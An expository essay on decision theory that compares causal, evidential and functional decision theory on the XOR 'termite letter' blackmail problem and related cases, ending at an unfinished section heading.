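The predictor might simply enjoy being right, or like to warn people. He might also have a commercial reason to write to refusers, if doing so makes other people pay. Suppose he can bind himself to the sending rule before he inspects any houses, and everyone knows that he has done so. Let p be the share of homeowners who would then pay. He earns D − c from each payer without termites and spends c on each refuser with termites, so the commitment is profitable if

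p(1 − q)(D − c) > (1 − p)qc

At even odds, with a demand of $1,000 and a letter that costs $1, he profits if more than one homeowner in a thousand would pay. If he faces a single homeowner who he knows will pay, the commitment costs him nothing, because he will never have to write to a refuser. The difficulty is making people believe he will keep the commitment, since when he meets a refuser with termites, he would rather save his dollar.

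Reputation could keep him to the rule instead, but a reputation for honesty would not be enough. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarizes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality because cutting it would cost them future profits. The predictor also has future profits to protect. He would lose his reputation for honesty by sending a false letter, so that reputation supplies λ, but he would not lose it by staying silent, so it gives him no reason to write to refusers.

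The sender would need a reputation for following the whole rule, which is harder to build. A homeowner who finds termites after receiving no letter cannot accuse him of breaking the rule unless she knows that he inspected her house and that she would have refused to pay. If he may never have inspected it, she learns as little from his silence as a buyer learns from the silence of a seller whose tests may have been inconclusive. He could deal with this by announcing which houses he has inspected.

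True letters to a few refusers who later found termites would also give him evidence about what happens to people who refuse. Even a perfect record lacks that evidence if everyone who ever received a letter has paid. The $1 he spends on each refuser is then a form of advertising, and b is whatever it adds to his later income.

The wording of the letter might contribute to this. Yudkowsky and Soares have the predictor write "I have sent you this letter iff" (if and only if) exactly one of the two situations holds. If this sentence is read as a statement about this one occasion, it is equivalent to the simple XOR claim that exactly one of the situations holds, because the homeowner has the letter. A profit-seeker could then truthfully send it to a payer without termites.

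If the same sentence is read as describing his rule, it also covers what he would have done if she had been a refuser with termites. A profit-seeker who would have stayed silent in that case cannot truthfully send that sentence to anyone. So if the homeowner is certain that he is honest about his rule, that honesty replaces the reward b, and she can infer from a letter and her refusal that she has termites, even though she knows he is greedy.

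A finite penalty for lying works less well here, because somebody has to discover the lie. Nobody can check what the sender would have done in a situation that never arose, unless he is a program whose code others can read. His position improves if he tells many homeowners that he writes to everyone for whom exactly one of the two situations holds. Failing to write to a single refuser with termites would then make that statement false in every letter he has sent. With 100 letters sent and a penalty of $1,000 for each, he would risk $100,000 to save $1, provided that somebody can find the refuser he left out.

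## What would have happened had the agent replied differently

Suppose a homeowner receives the XOR letter from a perfect predictor, refuses to pay, and finds termites. To say what would have happened if she had been willing to pay on receiving the letter, she has to give up one of three facts: that the letter came, that it was true, or that the house had termites. All three cannot hold if she would have paid.

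| Theory | What she gives up | What she imagines | Her loss in that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The termites | A true letter and a sound house | $1,000 |
| CDT | The truth of the letter | A false letter and termites | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | The arrival of the letter | No letter and termites | $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent decides by conditional probabilities, not by asking what would have happened, so her row shows what she assumes about paying while she is still deciding. CDT and FDT agents both assume the termites would still be there if they paid, so neither thinks paying could protect the house. They refuse to pay for different reasons, and a small change to the problem makes them disagree.

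### How each theory reaches its refusal

A causal graph of the case, similar to the one in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, has five variables: whether there are termites, whether the homeowner is predisposed to pay, whether the predictor sends the letter, whether she pays, and her payoff. The termites and her predisposition influence whether the predictor sends the letter. The letter and her predisposition influence whether she pays, and the termites and her choice determine her payoff.

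A CDT agent first takes account of the letter. Let r be the probability she now gives to termites. Only her payoff is downstream of her act, so r is the same whether she sets the act to "pay" or to "refuse":

EU(pay) = −$1,000 − r × $1,000,000

EU(refuse) = −r × $1,000,000

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever r is. With a perfect predictor, r also equals the probability she gives to refusing, because a true letter and a refusal together imply termites. As she realizes that she will refuse, r rises towards 1, and she ends up refusing while almost certain that her house is infested. She then values paying at about −$1,001,000, the payoff of someone who has termites, gets the letter and pays. A perfect predictor never writes to such a person. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when a CDT agent is asked what would have happened if she had paid, she describes a mistake by a predictor who, by assumption,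 makes none.

They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The mistake does the CDT agent no harm in the termite case, since she refuses anyway, but they regard it as a symptom of what goes wrong for her in other problems.

An FDT agent intervenes on a different variable, FDT(letter), the output of her decision procedure given the letter. This variable influences the predictor's forecast, and so whether the letter comes. It determines her act only if the letter comes. If no letter comes, a second variable, the procedure's output given no letter, determines her act. Neither variable affects whether there are termites.

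To evaluate paying, she sets FDT(letter) to "pay" and leaves the probability of termites at q, its value before any letter. The predictor now forecasts payment, so he writes only if the house is sound. With probability 1 − q she gets the letter and pays $1,000. With probability q she has termites, gets no letter and pays nobody. If she sets the variable to "refuse" instead, he writes only if there are termites, and she never pays. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the sums to the reader:

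EU(pay) = −q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000

EU(refuse) = −q × $1,000,000

At even odds these are −$500,500 and −$500,000, so she refuses.

Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent here intervenes on her decision procedure rather than her act, and she doesn't condition on the letter. The second difference is why she doesn't pay. If she also took the letter's arrival as given, setting the procedure's output to "pay" would imply a sound house and setting it to "refuse" would imply termites, so she would pay, just like an EDT agent.

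None of the papers includes a case in which CDT and FDT disagree about this letter, but one is easy to construct. Suppose termites are 90 percent likely and refusing costs $200, perhaps in lawyer's fees. A CDT agent who receives the letter refuses, because $200 is less than the $1,000 demanded. An FDT agent compares the average costs of the two policies. A payer gets the letter only when the house is sound, which is 10 percent of the time, so paying costs her $100 on average. A refuser gets it the other 90 percent of the time, so refusing would cost her $180 on average, and she therefore pays. In general, if q is the probability of termites, an FDT agent pays when the cost of refusing multiplied by q exceeds the demand multiplied by 1 − q. Her policy saves $80 on average as judged before any letter arrives, although once she has the letter, she spends $800 more than she would by refusing.

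### Decisions that make outcomes inconsistent

In an exchange that MIRI published, Nate Soares's correspondent raised a natural objection to refusing to pay. Before any letter arrives, the best plan is never to pay. But once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, anyone who pays must be in a world without termites, since otherwise there would be a contradiction. So paying seems best, and even seems to change whether there are termites.

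Soares denies the last step. The homeowner's reply determines which of two pairs of worlds is consistent. Each pair includes one world with termites and one without, so her reply does not determine how probable termites are.

Soares thinks every decision works this way. When a deterministic program examines its options and outputs the best one, any other output would contradict its code, so all but one of the options it considers are impossible from the start. Reasoning about impossible scenarios is therefore not in itself a flaw. Soares objects to CDT because agents who follow it reason about the wrong impossible scenarios, including ones in which a perfect predictor errs.

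This also explains how a refusal can help someone whose house is sound. To make his forecast, the predictor has to consider a homeowner who has no termites and receives the letter. If she would refuse, her refusal would contradict the letter, so he cannot truthfully send it. Her refusal in that scenario is why the scenario never happens. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do at a final move that rational players would never reach.

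The slogan is less comforting to a homeowner who has received the letter and intends to refuse. Her house has termites, and refusing won't change that. Her disposition to refuse saves $1,000 in the world where the house was sound. According to CDT, refusing also saves her $1,000 now, so she can refuse without accepting Soares's account. The account matters more in the example with lawyer's fees, where it would have her pay.

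Some statements can be true only of agents who follow a particular theory. In a case that Soares and Yudkowsky both use, an agent may take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and reversing her choice, after which she would need a hospital check costing $1,000. She is certain that she takes the $100 only if a ray has struck. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief correct. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, which would make that belief false. A truthful adversary could therefore make this prediction to an EDT agent but not to the other two. The XOR letter can be used on more agents, because a sender can truthfully send it to any refuser who has termites.

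### Whether a true report has to stay true

When the CDT agent considers replying differently, she imagines a situation in which an honest sender has sent a false letter. One defence of this reasoning is that honesty guarantees the truth of a statement only in the world where the speaker makes it. The predictor knows which world is actual, and his words need not be true in the other worlds the agent considers.

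Under this defence, if an agent using such a report knows in which scenarios its prediction could fail, she may be able to choose one of them and prove the predictor wrong. If she doesn't know, she cannot tell whether the prediction applies to the options she is comparing.

The opposing view is that she should assume the report is true in every scenario she considers. She already supposes that she makes different decisions, although her procedure allows only one, and supposing that the report is true in each case is no stranger. The report will be true whichever option she ends up taking. An oracle who announces that the world will follow the laws of physics is a similar case. In a deterministic world, an agent who considers an act she will not perform is considering a world where her brain departs from those laws, but she still wants to use physics to work out what the act would lead to.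 In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco also emphasizes the status of laws as predictors, in reply to a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for CDT under determinism.

This rule is dangerous by itself against a truthful adversary. If the homeowner assumes in every scenario that she has the letter and that it is true, then the only thing that can change with her reply is whether she has termites, so she pays. An FDT agent can accept that a perfect predictor's letters are always true because she does not assume that she would still have received this one if she were going to reply differently. An agent who reasons from a true report therefore also needs to ask whether she would have received it if she had been disposed to act differently.

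### Gallow's defence of causal decision theory

Foreknowledge raises the same question in a stricter form. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defines it as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, as when a time traveller reports what she saw. Gallow argues that decisions made with such knowledge pose no new problem for CDT, although several philosophers have thought they pose a special one.

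In one of Gallow's cases, there are two Christmas gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal, and Santa has already decided which is which. You may put a decorative sticker on either gift. An oracle reports from the future that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put it on your own gift?

The report has the same logical form as the XOR letter. It leaves two possibilities. Either you put the sticker on your gift and have the toy, or you put it on your sister's gift and she has the toy. Putting the sticker on your gift corresponds to paying, and your having the toy corresponds to a sound house. Gallow considers a version in which the sister has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and says she would be wasting the money. Someone who could see inside the gifts would see that paying would do her no good, whichever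 gift held the toy.

The causal order is different, however, because the predictor writes his letter before the homeowner replies, while the oracle's report is an effect of where the sticker goes. Gallow says that when you imagine putting the sticker on the other gift, you should not hold the report fixed, even though you have already heard it. If your gift actually has both the toy and the sticker, then moving the sticker would put it on the coal, and an accurate oracle would have reported something else. So the CDT agent need not imagine a mistaken oracle. She is still indifferent between the two gifts and would not pay for either choice, because moving the sticker does not move the toy.

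Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory that gives the opposite advice. The disagreement comes down to the order of two operations. Let C₀ be the agent's credences before she has any evidence, E her evidence, and D the desirability of each world. Let would(A) be the operation that moves the probability of each world to the worlds that would result from act A. The two theories assign an act these values:

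CDT: V(A) = (C₀ | E) · would(A) · D

Hitchcock: H(A) = ((C₀ · would(A)) | E) · D

A CDT agent learns the evidence before imagining the act, whereas Hitchcock's agent imagines the act first and then conditions on the evidence, which makes the evidence true in every scenario she compares. Suppose that in the sticker case the odds are even at the start and getting the toy is worth 1. CDT then assigns ½ both to putting the sticker on your own gift and to putting it on your sister's, while Hitchcock's formula assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

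Hitchcock's formula gives different answers for the XOR letter depending on how the homeowner describes her evidence. If her evidence is only that a letter arrived, she refuses to pay, because her reply does not cause the letter to arrive. She pays if her evidence is that the letter's statement is true. A truthful adversary would want her to think of the evidence in the second way.

Gallow holds that a CDT agent should still heed true reports about things her choice cannot affect. In another case, an oracle reveals that a fair coin will land tails, and the agent is offered a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. If she assumes that the coin would have a 50 percent chance of landing heads if she bet, she values the bet at $25 despite the oracle's report. CDT then tells her to bet, which Gallow calls terrible advice. The remedy is a rule that anything causally independent of her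 choice is held fixed when she considers what would happen if she bet. The coin then still lands tails, the bet is worth −$50, and she declines it.

On this rule, an agent holds fixed the facts that her choice cannot influence, and a true report stays true only so far as it describes those facts. The report about the coin describes such a fact, but the XOR letter also describes her own reply, so it can become false when she imagines replying differently. This gives CDT a principled reason to hold fixed whether there are termites, but not whether the letter is true.

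The argument will mostly persuade people who are already causalists. It relies on a distinction between controlling whether something is true and controlling what it is rational to believe about it, and Gallow accepts that not everyone will draw this lesson. An FDT agent can accept it for termites and still deny that the predictor's forecast is independent of her decision in the way that matters. Gallow also grants that CDT has older problems, including cases where its advice depends on what the agent expects to do.

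### The missing rule for impossible suppositions

FDT requires supposing that the agent's procedure returns an output it does not actually return. If the procedure is a mathematical function, this is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and that nobody has a good model for doing so.

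His first worry is about contradiction. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including absurdities, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, she could suppose that her procedure returned "pay" and derive both that the letter would come and that it would not.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would still be probabilities. The agent would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, but a probability function must assign probability 1 to everything that follows from what is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief, also applies to FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem requires the agent's beliefs to stay coherent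 when she supposes something.

Another worry is whether FDT, if it returned a different answer to this problem, would still return the same answers to other problems. If not, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's answer were not to have children, he might not exist. He values existing, so FDT's answer is to have them.

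Schwarz also points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by scenarios in which nobody performs it. In the termite letter case, for example, when the house is infested, the FDT agent's hypothetical for "pay" contains no letter and no payment, so it would be misleading to describe it as what would happen if she paid.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions about how a predictor would respond. The comparison is reasonable for a homeowner who has not yet worked out what she will do, but it fits less well once she knows that her procedure returns "refuse". They also consider letting her ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, which is logically possible.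 But the predictor examined her actual procedure, so she would still have to imagine him making his forecast as if her procedure behaved like the other one.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that the agent is the kind who pays in this situation. Someone could be that kind of agent, and this supposition is enough to handle the termite letter. If she sets her predisposition to "payer" in the ordinary causal graph, the predictor writes only if the house is sound, and at even odds of termites her expected payoff is again −$500,500. She still has to calculate that payoff without conditioning on the letter. FDT's verdict here therefore does not depend on a theory of impossible worlds.

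Such a theory matters more when nothing in how the agent is built connects her to the process that matches hers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT but reports an argument by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that nobody could ever properly define the hypotheticals FDT needs.

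### Pragmatic FDT

A later variant, pragmatic FDT, gives up the search for a general theory of impossible worlds. It relies on matches that an agent can actually find between her own decision process and other processes in the world. Let f be the rule that takes her inputs to her outputs, and let g be the rule of some other process. The two match if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

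g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

In words, we can get g's output by translating its input into the agent's terms, applying her rule, and translating the result back. The philosopher Will MacAskill had asked whether a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not is running the same algorithm. Pragmatic FDT does not require an answer, because a relabelling connects the two calculators either way. The match only has to cover the inputs and outputs that matter to the decision.

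The agent then follows four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. She looks for processes that probably match her own.
3. For each candidate, she finds the rule that would give her the most expected utility if adopting it also set the other process. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT assumes.
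4. She adopts the best such rule if it beats the CDT option. If none does, she follows CDT.

The agent can use ordinary evidence to establish a match. Faithful simulations of her and copies of her code on other machines are easy cases. When the processes are less transparent, she can give both many inputs and try to make their outputs differ. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check his record and run randomized trials to find out whether he is tracking her decisions or only something correlated with them. If Newcomb's predictor merely checks for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, there is no match, because changing her decision would not change her genes, so she takes both boxes.

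With the XOR letter, CDT already recommends refusing. The predictor's model of the homeowner matches her own decision process, but this gives her no reason to change, because refusing is also the best rule for him to predict she will follow. This holds only if she compares the rules before taking the letter into account, which the four steps do not specify. If she assumed that the letter had come and that the prediction would match whatever she chose, paying would imply that the house was sound, so she would pay instead of following CDT. Pragmatic FDT therefore avoids impossible suppositions, but it still requires the agent to set aside what she has observed.

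The variant also depends on the agent's skill at finding matches. If a real match is too hard for her to find, she acts as a CDT agent would. Its proposer accepts this, and warns that an agent who assumed she could always find a match might run into contradictions. He also concedes that a predictor could reward the agent for adopting her second-best rule rather than her best, and that the fixed procedure would then lead her to lose. That problem is arguably unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal standard, because the reward depends on how she ranks her options as well as on which one she takes.

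## Can an evidential agent avoid paying?

EDT is the only one of the three theories whose followers pay when they receive the termite letter. Some of its defenders reply that an EDT agent who understood herself or her situation better would refuse. The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the oldest reply of this kind, the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. Its usual illustration is the smoking lesion.

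### Knowing one's own inclinations

In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 percent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, and 1 percent of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who loves it, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an EDT agent who knows nothing more about herself faces the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking only $11,000, so she refrains.

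Eells objected that the lesion can influence her choice only by making her want to smoke, and she can feel that want (the "tickle") before she acts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking. An agent who notices that she would love a cigarette has therefore already learned that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 99 percent whatever she does next:

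EU(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

EU(refrain) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The evidential agent smokes, as CDT and FDT agents do. The craving "screens off" her act from the disease, meaning that once she knows about the craving, her act gives her no further evidence about her health.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence for the smoking lesion, but an agent who can feel whatever the predictor based his forecast on will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She then loses the million dollars that is EDT's main selling point. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out that the defence also requires an agent who can observe her own inclinations.

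Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the tickle defence does not help at all against the XOR letter, because an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. Casper agrees and turns the smoking lesion into a similar case. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she does not have it and will not smoke. Refraining is then conclusive evidence that she does not have the lesion, and her feelings cannot screen off a connection that has no exceptions.

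The claim is correct for an infallible predictor, but with a fallible one it depends on what he can foresee. Suppose the homeowner knows that she is inclined to pay but could still refuse. If the predictor forecasts from her inclination alone, he wrote because he expected her to pay, so her house has no termites whatever she does, and she can keep her money. If he also foresees when people will act against their inclinations, refusing again means that her house has termites.

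None of these papers puts numbers on the difference, but a short calculation does. Let s be the share of departures from inclination that the predictor foresees, and assume he is always right about people who follow their inclinations. As before, q is the probability of termites before any letter. For a homeowner who knows she is inclined to pay,

P(termites | letter, inclined to pay, refuse) = qs / [qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

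If she pays, the probability of termites is zero. If she refuses, and the prior odds of termites are even, the probability is s, the share of departures the predictor catches. She therefore pays $1,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000 whenever s is greater than 0.001. Self-knowledge stops her from paying only if the predictor misses more than 999 in every 1,000 departures.

The same calculation gives an odd result for the trading program that receives the $100 million demand. If the program finds itself inclined to pay, it refuses unless the researcher foresees more than about 99.8 percent of departures from its inclination. If it finds itself inclined to refuse, the e-mail is evidence that the scandal is real unless the program changes its mind, so it pays if he foresees more than about 0.8 percent of departures. Between those two figures, the program expects to do better by going against its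 inclination, whichever it is.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a related amendment to EDT called ratification, which allows an agent to choose only an act that she would still prefer after supposing she had decided on it. For the trading program in that middle range, neither act meets this condition. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratification partly because it sometimes forbids every option. Ratification permits paying when the predictor is infallible, since a homeowner who supposes she has decided to pay still prefers to pay.

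According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential agent refuses to pay only if she is already certain that she will refuse. The value of paying is then undefined in EDT, because she cannot condition on an act of probability zero. Following James Joyce, they reply that EDT cannot be called the correct theory of rational choice if its agents do well only when someone else has found the right act and convinced them that they will choose it.

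### An agent that cannot predict itself

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski tried applying the tickle defence to the trading program. The program recognizes that it is the kind of agent that pays, and infers that the researcher expected payment. When it supposes that it refuses, it still thinks the researcher expected payment, so refusing does not change the chance of a scandal, and it refuses. This contradicts the starting assumption that it pays. Demski found the argument implausible because a program that supposes it refuses would more likely suppose that this reasoning had gone wrong somewhere and that the researcher had foreseen the refusal.

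Demski then described a more exact version, in which the program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what its own code will do. Under what Demski calls the chicken rule, if the program can prove which act it will take, it takes a different one. This stops it from ruling out any act in advance, so it can always condition on each one.

The program cannot deduce that it will pay, because it cannot tell whether the chicken rule will be triggered. It is still sure that the researcher has forecast its act correctly, so refusing would still be evidence of a scandal, and it pays. The chicken rule saves EDT from having to condition on impossible acts, but it does so by removing the self-knowledge that the tickle defence needs.

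### The chance of being a simulation

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers a predictor who makes his forecast by simulating the agent reading the letter. The simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is simulated, or its reply would poorly predict the real agent's. The real agent therefore cannot rule out that she is the simulation. Treutlein argues that an agent with this uncertainty reasons more impartially, as if she did not yet know her position in the scenario.

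Uncertainty about whether it is being simulated could help an EDT agent avoid paying. The predictor has to show his simulation of the homeowner the letter before he knows whether he can truthfully send it, so the letter in the simulation may be false. A homeowner who might be the simulation therefore cannot conclude that her letter is true.

Whether the homeowner refuses to pay depends on how she updates on reading the message. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Treutlein. Suppose there is a 50% chance of termites, the demand is $1,000, the possible loss is $1,000,000, and the predictor simulates the homeowner once. The simulated homeowner loses no real money but cares about the real homeowner's finances.

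| Her reply | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Only the simulation reads the letter | Both read it |
| Refuse | Both read it | Only the simulation reads it |

At least one of the two reads the letter in every case. If she takes her evidence to be only that somebody in her position reads it at least once, it rules nothing out. The probability of termites is then one half whichever reply she considers:

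EU(pay) = −½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = −$500,500

EU(refuse) = −½ × $1,000,000 = −$500,000

She refuses to pay. This way of treating the evidence follows the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the disputed principle under which the prisoner John has no reason to rig his light.

Many philosophers reject that thesis. Suppose instead that she gives a possible situation twice the weight if it contains two readings of the letter. The probability of termites is then one third if she pays and two thirds if she refuses:

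EU(pay) = −⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 = −$334,000

EU(refuse) = −⅔ × $1,000,000 ≈ −$666,667

She pays the $1,000, because one simulation only halves the most that the predictor can charge her, from $1,000,000 to $500,000. With N simulations the limit is $1,000,000 / (N + 1), so he would have to simulate her about a thousand times before she refused. One simulation helps the trading program more, because scandals are rare. The most it would pay falls from $150 million to about $0.9 million, so it refuses the demand for $100 million.

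Even a homeowner who accepts the Relevance Limiting Thesis can be exploited. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a device of Michael Titelbaum's that removes duplicate experiences, and a predictor could use something similar. He tosses a coin to decide whether the simulated letter is on blue paper and the real one on white, or the other way round. Suppose the homeowner reads a blue letter. If she pays and the house is sound, both letters are read and one is certainly blue. If she pays and the house has termites, there is only the simulated letter, which has a 50 percent chance of being blue. The probability of termites if she pays is therefore one third again, and by the same reasoning it is two thirds if she refuses. So she pays, provided she expects to give the same reply to either colour.

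The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* concludes that uncertainty of this kind "seems to do the trick unambiguously" for an EDT agent. The claim holds in that problem however she counts, because the real box is full if she leaves the $1,000 and empty if she takes it. But her reply to the termite letter does not determine whether she has termites, so how she counts readings affects how likely she thinks termites are.

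The defence fails if the predictor doesn't need to simulate a reader. He might instead study the agent's source code, ask her friends, or look up how similar people have replied. It also fails if the real homeowner can find evidence that she is real. A strict honesty constraint could defeat it too, if the constraint covered what the predictor tells a simulation. He could not then show the simulation a letter that might be false, so he would have to predict her reply in some other way.

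### Keeping the letter out

Demski's suggestion that a forewarned EDT agent would block the researcher's e-mails also applies to the homeowner. If the chance of termites is 50% and she foresees that she would pay, she would spend up to $500 to block the letter. Demski considered this less pathological than reading the message and paying, but still an odd way to manage the news. Fallenstein compared blocking the message to an agent rewriting its own code, except that here the agent handicaps itself by external means.

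Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar precaution in a case they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1 not to. An EDT agent who knows the contents takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so if she doesn't pay, she expects to learn that the opaque box is empty. If she pays, she takes only the opaque box and very probably finds a million dollars in it. She therefore pays the dollar to avoid free information.

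This looks like just what Lewis meant when he said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but Isaacs and Levinstein do not base their argument on it. The agent is paying to stop her later self from making a choice she already regards as bad. If she could bind herself to take one box, she would do that instead and save the dollar.

The same is true of the homeowner who filters her mail. If she could freeze her bank account instead, she would have no reason to avoid the letter. She might welcome it, since a letter sent to someone who cannot pay means that she has termites. With the filter, she misses this warning, which could be valuable if termites are cheaper to treat early. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its followers never assign a negative value to information.

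Avoidance works only if the agent learns of the scheme before the letter arrives, because a homeowner who first learns of it from the letter can no longer block the letter.

### Paying only for better news

John's case supports the ostrich charge more strongly because he has no later choice to protect. He pays $1 to rig a light so that a red signal will be less informative, then waits to learn whether his captors will torture him.

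Isaacs and Levinstein give a version of the case that works even under the Relevance Limiting Thesis. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the other dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. He might have to pay twice, so an EDT agent is sure to pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

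The tickle defence does not help John, because the correlation depends on his choice, not on any feeling that comes before it. Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a variant for readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality. It replaces John's two rounds with twins who are sure they will choose alike.

They compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send her false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming but does not prevent any migraines. EDT does not recommend buying the false warnings, but learning that she had bought them in the past would be good news for her. John pays now because paying is evidence that he has already paid, and having already paid would make the red light he sees less worrying.

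One-boxers like to defend EDT by asking two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. This case also lets two-boxers turn that question against EDT, because John's captors torture people who pay just as often as people who do not, and those who pay are a dollar or two poorer. The XOR letter can support the same reply, since payers have termites as often as refusers do and also lose money to the predictor.

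Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT in two books, replies that "ostrich-like" can mean several things. On the definition he prefers, a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because an agent deciding whether to take it relies on her present beliefs, and according to those beliefs, taking it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and do not want to argue over the word, but they maintain that John's payment is a mistake.

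### Choosing a policy before the letter

An EDT agent can refuse without any of these devices if she chooses her policy before she takes any message into account. For a policy π,

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

She compares the policies without conditioning on the letter, which may or may not arrive under either one. Before it arrives, being a payer or a refuser tells her nothing about whether there are termites. If the odds of termites are even, refusing is therefore worth $500 more to her on average than paying, just as it is to an FDT agent, so she refuses.

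This works only if, before the letter arrives, her policy is not evidence about whether she has termites. Suppose that cautious people are more likely both to pay and to look after their houses. If payers have termites even 0.05 percentage points less often than refusers, an EDT agent who chooses among policies will choose to pay. The tickle defence does help here, because if she already knows how cautious she is, her policy gives her no further evidence about her house.

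She can still use some of what she learns later. If an inspector who knows nothing about her policy tells her that termites are 90 percent likely, she can compare the policies again using 90 percent. But she has to set aside evidence that she might not have received under a different policy.

Ignoring that evidence can cost her money she knows she will not get back. In the example where termites are 90 percent likely and refusing costs $200 in lawyer's fees, she pays the sender $1,000, just as an FDT agent does. Casper describes a simpler case, usually called counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $1, and on heads, he gives her $10 if he has determined that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4.50 on average. Once the coin lands tails, she gains nothing by paying, so an EDT agent who updates on the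 result keeps her dollar, while one who sticks to her policy pays it.

She also needs to decide how early a standpoint to adopt. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses the earliest one possible. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life. This protects her against letters she never expected, but her reply depends on how likely she would have thought such letters and termites were before she knew anything about the world.

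Other defenders of EDT prefer to keep updating and to make commitments where they can. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which is mainly about bets and uncertainty over one's own location, argues that an agent may reasonably commit in advance to acts she would not otherwise choose at the time. It also notes that an EDT agent who adopts a rule close to the Relevance Limiting Thesis can still be led, over time, into a set of bets that is certain to lose. On this view, the homeowner should commit to refusing if she gets the chance before any letter arrives, but she pays if the letter comes first.

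## Honest threats and the agents that pay them

The sender of the termite letter has no power over the termites. Suppose instead that he can do the damage himself and threatens to do it unless the homeowner pays. In this case paying prevents the harm, so CDT and EDT agents have the same reason to pay, and only an FDT agent refuses.

### What honesty adds to a threat

A threat is a statement about what the sender will do, so he can make it true by doing it. Let D be the demand, e what he loses by carrying out the threat, and λ the lying penalty, which he now incurs if he breaks his word. The papers on these cases do not include a lying penalty, so the calculations below extend them.

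If the victim refuses, the sender loses e by going ahead and λ by backing down. He therefore carries out the threat if and only if

λ > e

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the baron and the countess would each lose 100 units if he exposed the affair. If he loses nothing by breaking his word, she can refuse his demand for 10 units and expect him to keep quiet, because he would only lose by talking. If λ, his loss from breaking his word, is more than 100, she should believe his threat. Honesty also makes his promise to stay silent after she pays credible, which gives her more reason to pay.

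But when someone refuses, he loses the smaller of e and λ:

| Would she pay? | What he gets by threatening | What he gets by staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | D | 0 |
| No | −min(e, λ) | 0 |

A perfect predictor therefore threatens only people who would pay, and he never has to carry out a threat. The sender of the XOR letter needed some extra reward for writing to refusers, but a blackmailer does best by leaving them alone, so he needs no motive beyond greed. Refusing also achieves more against blackmail, because anyone the blackmailer expects to refuse escapes the harm altogether.

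If he is unsure of her, and thinks she will pay with probability p, he threatens her when

p × D > (1 − p) × min(e, λ)

With the baron's figures and a large λ, he has to be about 91 percent sure that she will pay. A less honest baron would risk less, but his threat would work only on someone who overestimated his honesty.

### Mechanical blackmail

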